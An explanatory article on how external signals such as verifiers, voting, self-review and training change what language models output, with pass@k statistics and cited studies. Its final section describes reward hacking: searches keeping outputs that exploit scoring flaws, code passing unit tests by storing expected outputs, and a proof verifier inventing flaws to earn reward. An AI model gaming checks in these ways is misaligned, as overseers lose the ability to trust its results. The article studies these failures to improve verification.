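# What external signals add to a trained language model's output distribution

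## Output distributions, and telling a new behaviour from a rare one

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Developers fit its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its calculations, to a large body of writing, and usually train it further on examples, rewards or both. The weights are fixed after training, but the model's output can still change a great deal. A user may give it a document, let it run code, or discard every answer that fails a test. Each of these uses an external signal, which is information that reaches the model or its training from outside its own weights and samples. Researchers disagree about how much such signals add. A signal may only make an occasional behaviour more common, or it may lead to behaviour that the model would almost never have produced alone.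 Telling these cases apart takes some elementary probability.

### From token probabilities to whole answers

A language model works in tokens, short strings of characters that often make up a word or part of one. It takes all the text so far (its context) and computes a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so that every value is positive and the values add up to 1. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and runs the model again, until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The output distribution is the set of these response probabilities for all possible responses to an input.

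The context changes this distribution while the weights stay fixed. If a page of a train timetable is added to the context, the right departure time goes from one guess among hundreds to the most likely continuation. Sampling settings also change the distribution. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax; values below 1 favour the tokens that were already likely, and values above 1 flatten the differences. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities total at least p, and discards the rest. If a token has a probability of 1% and the only other candidate has 99%, a temperature of 0.6 cuts the weaker token to about 0.05%. A top-p of 0.95 removes it, because the other token alone covers the required 95%. Many published evaluations use a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95.

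### Why bare possibility settles nothing

A softmax over finite logits never returns zero. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model sampled without truncation therefore gives some probability to every finite text its generation rules allow. Even a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution after astronomically many tries. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, though they use large sampling budgets to argue that reinforcement learning does not take a model beyond what its base model can do, a conclusion still in dispute. Without truncation, then, the answer to "can the model produce this at all?" is yes for every model and every allowed text. Turning on top-p can change the answer to no, even though it changes nothing the model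 learned.

The probability of a single text is also a poor criterion, because even ordinary answers are extremely improbable. Wu and colleagues measured the entropy (the spread of the next-token probabilities) of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, on mathematics questions. It averaged 0.44 natural-log units per token, over answers of about 10,400 tokens. At that rate, a typical answer of that length has a probability of very roughly 1 in 10^2000. If the probability threshold for a single text were high enough for a person to check by sampling, it would exclude nearly everything the model writes.

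Wu and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the responses that a verifier accepts. A verifier is a procedure that judges correctness, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker. This sum is the question's success rate, the chance that one sampled response passes. A question is accessible at a threshold ε if its success rate exceeds ε. Researchers can't compute the sum directly for long answers, so they estimate it by sampling responses and counting how many pass.

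### Counting solved problems

The usual count is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A benchmark's score is the average over its problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's code model Codex, made this measure standard. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 hand-written Python problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100. Three of the paper's example problems had per-sample success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, and even the last has a 39% chance of being solved at least once in 100 samples.

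Since p is unknown, Chen and colleagues draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. A tempting shortcut puts the observed share c/n in place of p in the simpler formula. With one correct sample out of 200, the shortcut gives a pass@100 of 39% and the estimator gives 50%. The shortcut comes out too low on average, because the curve flattens as p rises: overestimating p adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away.

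The estimator needs independent draws and an n that is reasonably large relative to k. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), a paper on coding agents, is largely about one way of breaking the independence condition, which is to use the number of test cases run on a single program as n, even though ten tests of one program are still one attempt.

The middle column below gives the chance of seeing at least one success in n attempts when a model's true success rate on a problem is one in a thousand. The right-hand column gives the upper bound on the true rate, at 95% confidence, when all n attempts fail. This bound, which Wu and colleagues also use, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

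| Samples drawn | Chance of at least one success at a true rate of 0.001 | Upper bound on the true rate after no success |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8% | 31% |
| 128 | 12% | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 64% | 0.29% |
| 4,096 | 98% | 0.07% |
| 8,192 | 99.97% | 0.04% |

If a model fails all n attempts at a problem, its success rate under those sampling settings is probably below 3/n. A model that fails 128 times in a row may therefore still solve the problem once in 50 attempts on average. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion than such failures support when it treats consistent failure over a vast number of attempts as a sign that a problem lies beyond a model's "intrinsic reasoning boundary".

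The line between a new behaviour and a rare one is a convention. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls a problem out of reach if 256 samples have at most a 40% chance of solving it, which means a success rate of about 0.2% or less per sample. The once-in-a-thousand problem is out of reach by that rule, although 4,096 samples would almost certainly solve it. Zhou acknowledges that the cut-offs "are not fundamental constants".

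A model's solvable set is the set of problems it solves at least once within a stated number of samples. After a change to the model or its aids, some problems may enter the set (expansion) and others leave it (shrinkage). Comparing only the number of problems solved before and after can miss both changes. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a model solved 12 of 50 language questions before reinforcement learning and 12 after it, but only 10 questions were in both sets.

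Some turnover of this kind is bound to be due to chance. When the same model makes two separate runs of 1,024 attempts at a problem with a success rate of 0.001, exactly one of the runs contains a success 46% of the time. The comparison then shows an expansion or a shrinkage even though the model hasn't changed. A handful of newly solved problems is therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the sampling or raises the budget on those problems.

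### What pass@k misses

When a problem has few possible answers, a model given many tries can get it right by guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper than the one on coding agents with the same short title, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved all of them with 8,192 samples per problem, but picking among the 30 values at random would solve 97% of them within 100 tries. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k curves for this reason.

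To see whether a base model's rare successes were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to problems it solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one correct answer with sound reasoning. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, 5 of 6 did, after they set aside one ambiguous case. Luck therefore does not explain the model's success on most of these problems, though 31 problems is a small sample.

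*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds the check into its metric, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the written reasoning (the chain of thought) and the final answer are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model grades the reasoning, with some manual checks of its grades. This removes many lucky guesses but introduces the grader's mistakes. Over many attempts, rare mistakes matter for the same reason that rare successes do. A grader that wrongly accepts one bad attempt in 1,000 has a 64% chance of accepting at least one of 1,024 bad attempts.

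Sampling temperature also affects pass@k comparisons. For a model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because more varied samples are more likely to include a correct one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, raised the temperature or the top-p value of models they had trained and saw pass@k improve at large k. They call pass@k an "informative but not exhaustive indicator" of what a model can reach. If two models have different best temperatures, a comparison at one shared temperature favours the model it suits better.

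Authors also disagree about the right k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, on the ground that larger ones give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the answer by luck and make models harder to tell apart. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) stops at 8, with only 8 samples per problem, and treats the result as a measure of expanded capability. Small budgets are sensible for ranking models with little compute, but they cannot support a claim about expansion, because a model that fails on all 8 samples may still have a success rate of 31%.

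Even for ranking, pass@k can be unstable. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) ranked 11 models on four mathematics competitions, with up to 80 trials per question. On two of the competitions, pass@k with k of 2, 4 or 8 often failed to reach a final ranking within those 80 trials. On the other two, it needed about 70 and 49 trials on average, compared with 44 and 27 for the paper's own method, which estimates each success rate with an interval around it. With no prior evidence, that method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy. It can identify which model is more reliable, but not which can reach a rare solution.

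### Scoring breadth and reliability together

Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. They compare two hypothetical models. Model A succeeds half the time on every problem, while model B always succeeds on half the problems and never on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@10 favours A, with 99.9% against 50% for B. Cover@τ shows each model's strength: at τ = 0.2, A covers every problem and B covers half, while at τ = 0.8, A covers none and B still covers half.

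The two measures have an exact relation:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ.

Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, and the weight shifts towards thresholds near zero as k grows. For k = 1, all thresholds count equally. For k = 128, the weighted average threshold is below 0.8%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether a model succeeds at least occasionally. The choice of threshold can change which model ranks higher. On problems unlike those in training, two related reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and GSPO, gave nearly equal pass@1 scores of 17.9% and 18.0%. GRPO covered more problems at τ = 0.2 (22.7% against 20.3%), and GSPO covered more at τ = 0.8 (15.4% against 12.0%).

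*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes a family of metrics related to pass@k. G-Pass@k at a threshold τ is the probability that at least a share τ of k drawn samples is correct. With a very small τ this is the same as pass@k, and with τ = 1 every sample must be correct. A problem with a success rate of 0.9 scores almost exactly 1 on pass@8 but only 0.43 if all eight samples must be correct. A variant, mG-Pass@k, averages G-Pass@k over thresholds from 0.5 to 1.

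The low end of these curves matters most for questions about new behaviour, but as the table above shows, measuring a success rate near zero takes thousands of samples. None of the curves measures the variety of correct solutions either. *LUMOS* (2026) notes that pass@k ignores this diversity, so a model could lose all but one of its ways of solving a problem without any change in its score.

### Three meanings of "new"

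A behaviour can be new in the sense that it was rare and has become likely. Wu and colleagues found a clear example in a set of graph-colouring puzzles. The base model solved practically none of them with one or two attempts, 41% with 1,024 attempts and 90% with 4,096. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88% on the first attempt. An evaluator who allowed only two attempts per puzzle would have reported that training created the skill.

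Zhou describes the idealised mathematics of such a shift, as do Wu and colleagues. If correct responses have a total probability w, a reward for correctness changes this to we^β / (we^β + 1 − w), where β sets how strongly the reward counts. This multiplies the odds of success by e^β, so a success rate of exactly zero stays at zero. Multiplying the odds by 999 raises a success rate of 0.001 to 0.5, which a user would notice at once.

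A behaviour can also be new as a whole even when its parts are familiar. If a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right half the time once the earlier steps are in place, the complete solution appears about once in 1,024 attempts. With forty such steps, it appears about once in a trillion attempts, too rarely to find with any realistic sampling budget. But if someone checks each step and asks for another try after a mistake, the model completes all forty steps in an average of about 80 tries at individual steps. Whether the finished solution counts as new depends on whether one applies the threshold to steps or to whole answers.

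The last meaning covers behaviour that depends on information the weights lack, such as the contents of a private file, this morning's share price or a six-digit lock code drawn at random after training ended. The softmax gives the right code some probability. But if the draw was uniform and nothing about it has reached the model, the model's chance of producing the code in one attempt, averaged over all possible codes, is at most one in a million, whatever its weights. More training on old data will not help. Someone has to show the model the code or let it try codes on the lock, where each rejection rules one out.

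### Three routes for an external signal

A signal can select which of a model's responses to pass on without changing the model's distribution. If the system samples until a perfect verifier accepts, the accepted responses follow the model's own distribution restricted to correct responses, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Wu and colleagues derive the same distribution as the limit of idealised reward training as β grows without bound. In that ideal case, selection and training differ in who does the computation and when. At a success rate of 0.001, selection needs about 1,000 samples for every accepted answer, while training does its computation in advance. Pass@k describes selection in the best case, where an oracle always recognises a correct attempt.

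A signal can also enter through the context, as an instruction, a document, an error message or the output of a calculator. It changes the probabilities of all later tokens while the weights stay fixed. For example, including a six-digit code in the prompt can raise the probability that the model outputs that code from one in a million to near certainty, but the effect ends once the text leaves the context.

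Finally, a signal can change the model's weights, which affects its response to every later input. The effect depends on the kind of training. According to Zhou, pass-or-fail rewards on a model's own samples mostly shift probability among responses it already produces. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model to reproduce a stronger model's responses, can add solutions that the model would almost never have sampled on its own.

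## Selecting among a model's own samples, with and without an outside check

A fixed model can give many different answers to one question, so a system needs a way to choose which one the user sees. The simplest methods use only the model. They can take the most common answer among its samples, favour text to which the model assigns a high probability, or have the model reread its own answer. These methods work when the model favours correct answers, but each can make the results worse when it doesn't. An outside check, such as a set of unit tests, removes this dependence on the model's preferences, but the selection is then only as reliable as the check.

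### Voting and sharpening

Majority voting, or self-consistency, samples several responses and returns the most common final answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this with GPT-3.5 on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Accuracy rose from 76.7% with one response to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. A debate in which copies of the model criticised one another's answers, also using nine responses, reached only 83.0%.

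A majority vote tends to select the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 9 samples is then right 73% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples is right 98% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 27% and 2%.

Voting also discards correct answers that are in the minority. On 8,099 of the harder multiple-choice questions in the MMLU-Pro test, *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) found a gap of about 6 points between a 16-sample vote and a perfect selector, which is counted correct whenever any of the 16 samples is right. Some of the gap is due to lucky guesses. The paper's rule for combining the samples recovered 2.2 points of the gap.

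More reasoning of the same kind rarely changes the majority vote's result. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports that, at one setting, additional reasoning overrode the vote in 4.5% of cases, executed programs in 19.9%, and a more accurate helper model in 41.1%. An override can be wrong, so these figures measure disagreement with the vote rather than improvement.

Unlike voting, sharpening doesn't require final answers that a program can compare, so it applies to any text. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) samples from the power distribution, which is obtained by raising the probability of every complete response to a power α and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With Karan and Du's preferred α of 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

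Lowering the temperature does something similar to each token but ignores what can follow it. In an example adapted from Karan and Du, a model writes the two-letter answer "ab" with a probability of 44.4%, and "ba" and "bb" with 27.8% each. With α = 2, the power distribution gives "ab" a probability of 56%. Sampling letter by letter at the matching temperature of 0.5 gives it only 39%, because "b" is the more likely first letter and the lower temperature makes it even more likely.

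Nobody can compute the power distribution directly for long texts, since the rescaling needs a sum over all possible responses. Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that needs only ratios of probabilities. Their algorithm writes a block of up to 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything from there to the end of the block. It accepts the new version with probability

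min(1, [p(new)^α · q(old)] / [p(old)^α · q(new)]),

where p is the base model's probability for a version and q is the probability that the rewriting step would have produced it. After ten such attempts the algorithm adds the next block. The table gives some of the resulting accuracies, in per cent. For the last column, Karan and Du trained the models on mathematics problems with the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO.

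| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval (Python) | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval (Python) | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling gains 25 points on MATH500, but low temperature alone gains 19, and power sampling generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Its pass@k curve meets the base model's at large k, so it makes good solutions more frequent without enlarging the set of problems the model can solve.

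Later tests found smaller gains. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already captures much of the benefit of a low temperature. Power sampling added 2.35 to 3.5 points on MATH-500 across three base models. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. On the harder AIME competition, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

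The same experimenters then took the next token from a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning wherever its most likely token differed from the base model's, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. The useful token at those positions was not the base model's most likely one, so a method that gives more weight to tokens the base model already favours will probably miss it.

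Best-of-N sampling, a simpler method than power sampling, draws N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that it often matched or beat a fast approximation of power sampling. The paper also found that accurate sharpening was worthwhile only where the base model was already reasonably good at the task.

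Sharpening can even make voting less accurate. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) describes the loss of diversity and the risk that repeated samples consistently agree on a wrong answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time, through 60 differently worded solutions with a probability of 1% each, and writes a single wrong solution the other 40% of the time. A vote among ordinary samples will usually be right. Sharpening by squaring these probabilities gives the wrong solution 96% of the total, so the vote fails almost every time.

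### Asking a model to review its own answer

In 2023, several papers reported that language models improved their answers after criticising them. Huang, Chen and colleagues traced some of these gains to experimenters using the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. With this stopping rule, GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Without it, two rounds of review lowered GPT-3.5's scores to 74.7% and 41.8%, and GPT-4's score on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%.

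The stopping rule is itself a strong external signal. CommonSenseQA questions have five options. Guessing at random among the remaining options, with two more tries on each question first answered wrong, would have raised accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Almost all of the reported gain on that test could have come from the answer key.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, arithmetic and causal reasoning. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The change in accuracy follows from three numbers:

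change = (1 − initial accuracy) × recovery rate − initial accuracy × harm rate.

The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. With a recovery rate of 40% and a harm rate of 3%, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains about 14 points, but one that starts at 95% loses almost a point because it has few mistakes to correct.

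Llama-3.1-8B gained the most on arithmetic, rising from 17.4% to 43.0% even though revision made 44 of its 230 correct answers wrong. The starting score is very low for that model on school problems, so part of the gain may come from answers it first failed to finish or format properly. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, started with 1,220 correct answers out of 1,319, then corrected 27 mistakes and introduced 31. A token limit had cut off about half of its first attempts, so this result tests its reasoning under a tight length limit.

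Reasoning models already reread their work before they give a final answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight such models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to find each point where a response reached a candidate answer. More than 90% of the passages after the first candidate left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The rereading used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy.

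Models also don't reread more on harder problems. Kang and colleagues saw more rereading on easy problems than on hard ones. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) likewise found a higher share of reflective steps on MATH500 than on the harder AIME problems.

Examples with a lot of rereading are still useful for training. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on responses with either one or six candidate answers, using the same number of training tokens. The six-answer version was about 4 points more accurate, and nearly all of the gain came from better first answers.

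### When checking is easier than answering

Self-review can help only if a model separates right answers from wrong ones better than it produces right ones. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this with the generation-verification gap, which is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting by its own judgement, minus their accuracy before. Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the model accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 69% are right, so the gap is 9 points. If the model accepts 90% of both, accuracy stays at 60% and the gap is zero.

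Song and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from base models of several families. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models and the older Llama-2 7B had no positive gap, although they solved a fair number of problems. With some methods, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 37 models and nine tests, with models judging their own answers, those of related models and those of models from other families. Self-checking brought the smallest gains, and checking across families the largest. Stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models also gain little because they already check their work while answering, which leaves less for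 a second check to find. Phrases typical of self-checking appeared in 96% of Qwen3's responses, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

A different model's verdict is an outside signal, and it seems to be useful because that model makes different mistakes. A model's own probabilities can also be of some use in choosing among its answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, drew 50 answers per question from each of seven models and kept the answer with the highest probability. This often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

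They explain the result by the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most likely response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every input. They call shifting a model towards responses it scores highly "sharpening". Like selection with a verifier, sharpening can happen when the model is used or in advance, by fine-tuning the model on its own best-scoring responses.

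### What the data-processing inequality rules out

A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to forbid such gains. Let W be a fact about the world, M a model's weights and Y any text sampled from the model. If W can affect Y only through M, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M).

Here I(A; B) is the mutual information of A and B, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The inequality applies to votes, self-review and retraining on Y, because each only processes what M already contains. By this argument, a model cannot improve itself without outside information.

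The argument holds for facts about the world. The weights contain no information about the lock code in the earlier example, and voting or retraining won't add any. But the premise is worth checking in each case, because a prompt, a retrieved page or a human decision about which samples to keep can carry information about W, and then the bound no longer applies.

The argument fails for consequences of information the model already has, because mutual information ignores how much computation it takes to derive them. For example, 8,633 is the product of two primes and completely determines them, so by this measure any text that contains 8,633 already contains its factors. A model may still name them only rarely. If it proposes pairs of numbers and multiplies each pair, it will eventually find that 89 × 97 matches, without having learned any new fact about the world. Huang, Block and colleagues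 answer the objection this way, arguing that self-improvement extracts knowledge that was hard to reach and that the gain is computational.

The experiments fit this division. Song and colleagues found that most models could not improve themselves on information retrieval, where the model's weights either contain the answer or don't. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, where a wrong answer often contradicts the question.

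### Training on one's own votes and outputs

If a vote is usually right, it can replace the answer key in training. Test-time reinforcement learning samples many answers to a question, treats the most common one as correct and rewards the samples that agree with it. When the most common answer is wrong, the reward strengthens the error. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e, about 2.7. After five rounds, the model gives the wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one 0.5% of the time.

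*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recorded such a case with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. The most common answer was almost never correct, and during training the share of samples that agreed with it approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the method is least safe on harder questions, where a model has the most to learn. To address this, the paper gives more weight to votes that pass a check by an external tool.

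Repeated self-training also stops helping. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the generation-verification gap fell to zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's capacity, and the answers became less diverse.

Training on unfiltered output causes a different kind of loss, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences a model writes, and its successor trains on only 1,000 of those sentences. The phrase will be missing from the training data 37% of the time. When that happens, a successor that fits the data exactly will never write it. Rare material disappears first, and over many generations the rest narrows too. If a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous curve, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each time, and less than 1% of it remains after 500 rounds.

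Human text prevents this because it still contains what the model has lost. If fresh human text makes up 10% of every training set, a vanished phrase returns on average to 10% of its original frequency in the next generation and to 90% after 22 generations. Old human text also works if the developer keeps it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models degraded when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but avoided collapse when the output was added to the original human data. Song and colleagues mention reliable filtering as a further safeguard. Each of these safeguards relies on information that the latest model did not generate.

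### Repeated sampling with an outside check

With a perfect check, extra samples can only help. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) tested repeated sampling on real faults in software projects. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2 repaired 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts, where a fault counted as repaired if at least one attempt passed the project's tests. In areas without an automatic check, voting and learned scoring models stopped improving after several hundred samples. *Trust but Verify!* (2025), a survey of verification methods, reports that the advantage of methods with a verifier grows with the amount of computation.

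Unit tests and proof checkers add different things. The expected outputs in a unit test record what somebody wants a program to do, which the model may have no way to infer. A proof checker's verdict follows entirely from the statement, the proof and the rules of logic, so it adds no information about the world. The checker helps because it reliably performs a computation that the model might get wrong.

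Checks help most when they apply to parts of a solution, as in the earlier example with forty steps. When each step is hard, they greatly reduce the number of attempts needed even for a five-step solution. Suppose the model gets each step right once in 100 tries, given that the earlier steps are right. It then produces a fully correct solution about once in 10 billion attempts (100^5). If a check after each step lets the model retry that step until it is right, the model needs about 500 attempts at single steps on average to finish the solution, and about 900 are enough 95% of the time.

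The computation saved depends on whether the check can identify steps that lead to a solution. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not lead to a proof, and most unit tests need a complete program. In such cases the search has to backtrack and try other routes, which increases the computation again.

No program can yet fully check a proof written in ordinary prose, so DeepSeek trained a model to do it. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, and the researchers trained a verifier to match the scores, then used it to train a single model that both writes and reviews proofs.

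For the hardest problems, this model starts by writing 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. The software keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight reviews, preferably ones that report a fault. The model writes a revised proof for every pair, and the cycle repeats until a proof passes all 64 reviews, up to a limit of 16 times. Expert graders gave its solutions to the 2024 Putnam competition 118 out of 120 points; the best human contestant scored 90. By this stage the model does the checking itself, but its checking depends on human judgements that the original model did not have.

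General-purpose models can do something similar when a program organises the work. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. In the first experiments, Gemini used general hints for two of the five, and solving those two without hints took more computation.

### Evolutionary search with a scoring program

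A pass-or-fail check gives no guidance until a sample passes. If a program can score partial success, the search can build on its best attempts. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) describes FunSearch, which works this way with a fixed language model.

One of its problems concerned cap sets. Take the 6,561 points of an eight-dimensional grid with three values per coordinate, and choose as many as possible so that no three lie on a line (lines wrap around at the edges). A person first wrote a short program that goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one that completes no line. Only the function that assigns the priorities was left open, and the search for it ran in a loop:

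1. The software picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, with a preference for high scores.
2. It puts them into the model's context, the weaker one first, and the model writes a further version.
3. The software runs the program with the new function and discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. A scoring program checks the resulting set and counts its points.
5. The new function goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

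The database consists of separate populations so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach. The software periodically empties the weaker populations and restarts them from the best functions in the others.

After very many rounds, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions. The largest previously known had 496. Anyone can confirm the result by checking, for each of the 130,816 pairs of points, that the third point on their line is not in the set. Finding such a set is far harder, because the grid has 2^6561 subsets. The definition of the problem already determined whether a set of 512 existed, so the search added no new information about the world in the sense of the data-processing inequality. But the set was new to mathematicians, and the model could not have recalled it from its training data.

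The score in this loop selects among samples. It also determines which programs go into the context, which changes the distribution the next samples come from. Success in many small steps therefore accumulates, as in the five-step example.

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's 2025 successor, evolves entire programs instead of one function. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) trains the model during the search, applying reinforcement learning to the single problem being solved. The rationale is that a discovery lies outside the training data and that the model's own attempts are the most useful material for learning about it. With the same model and computing budget, this method did significantly better than ThetaEvolve, an earlier system that also updates the model's weights.

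*CURIO* (2026) adds a reward for exploration to such training. The paper compares this approach with SimpleTES, which keeps the model fixed and relies on parallel attempts, refinement and stored histories. It treats search and learning as complementary.

The recombination step can work without a score. In *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), the model repeatedly reads a group of its own candidate solutions and writes an improved one, which can combine good fragments from different attempts. Without an outside score, the model has to judge which fragments are good itself, so the limits of self-review still apply.

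### When the check is wrong

If software samples until a check accepts, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f),

where p is the model's success rate, t the share of right answers that the check accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Lu and colleagues call this the limit of what such sampling can achieve. For an easy problem a few false acceptances hardly matter. For a problem with a success rate of one in 1,000, a check that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones yields accepted answers that are right only 9% of the time.

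More samples do not fix this, and they make it worse on problems the model cannot solve. With the same 1% error, a single attempt at such a problem produces a wrong answer that passes the check once in 100 cases, while a thousand attempts almost always produce at least one. The system then returns an apparently verified answer to nearly every question, including those it cannot solve.

Errors in checking steps also compound along a chain. In the five-step example, if the check wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps, only half of the accepted steps are correct, and all five are correct 3% of the time. If it wrongly accepts 0.1%, all five are correct 62% of the time. Even the weaker step check is useful when combined with a perfect check of the finished solution, because the software can discard failed chains and start again. This takes about 7,800 step-draws in total, instead of 10 billion whole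 attempts. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified model of reasoning, in which even a weak check of each step raises accuracy as long as its two error rates stay within certain bounds.

Exploitable flaws in the scoring are a worse problem than random errors, because a search that keeps whatever scores well will also keep whatever exploits those flaws. If the cap-set program had checked only some of the pairs, FunSearch could have filled the set with points whose lines the program hadn't checked, raising the score without any mathematical progress. A program can pass unit tests by storing the expected outputs. A proof checker can accept a valid proof of a statement that someone mistranslated into formal language.

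Shao and colleagues trained a verifier whose reward depended on how close its score came to the experts' score. When reviewing a flawed proof, it could therefore earn the full reward by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. They trained a second model to judge whether the reported flaws were real, and added its verdict to the reward. The average quality of the reviews, as judged by that second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

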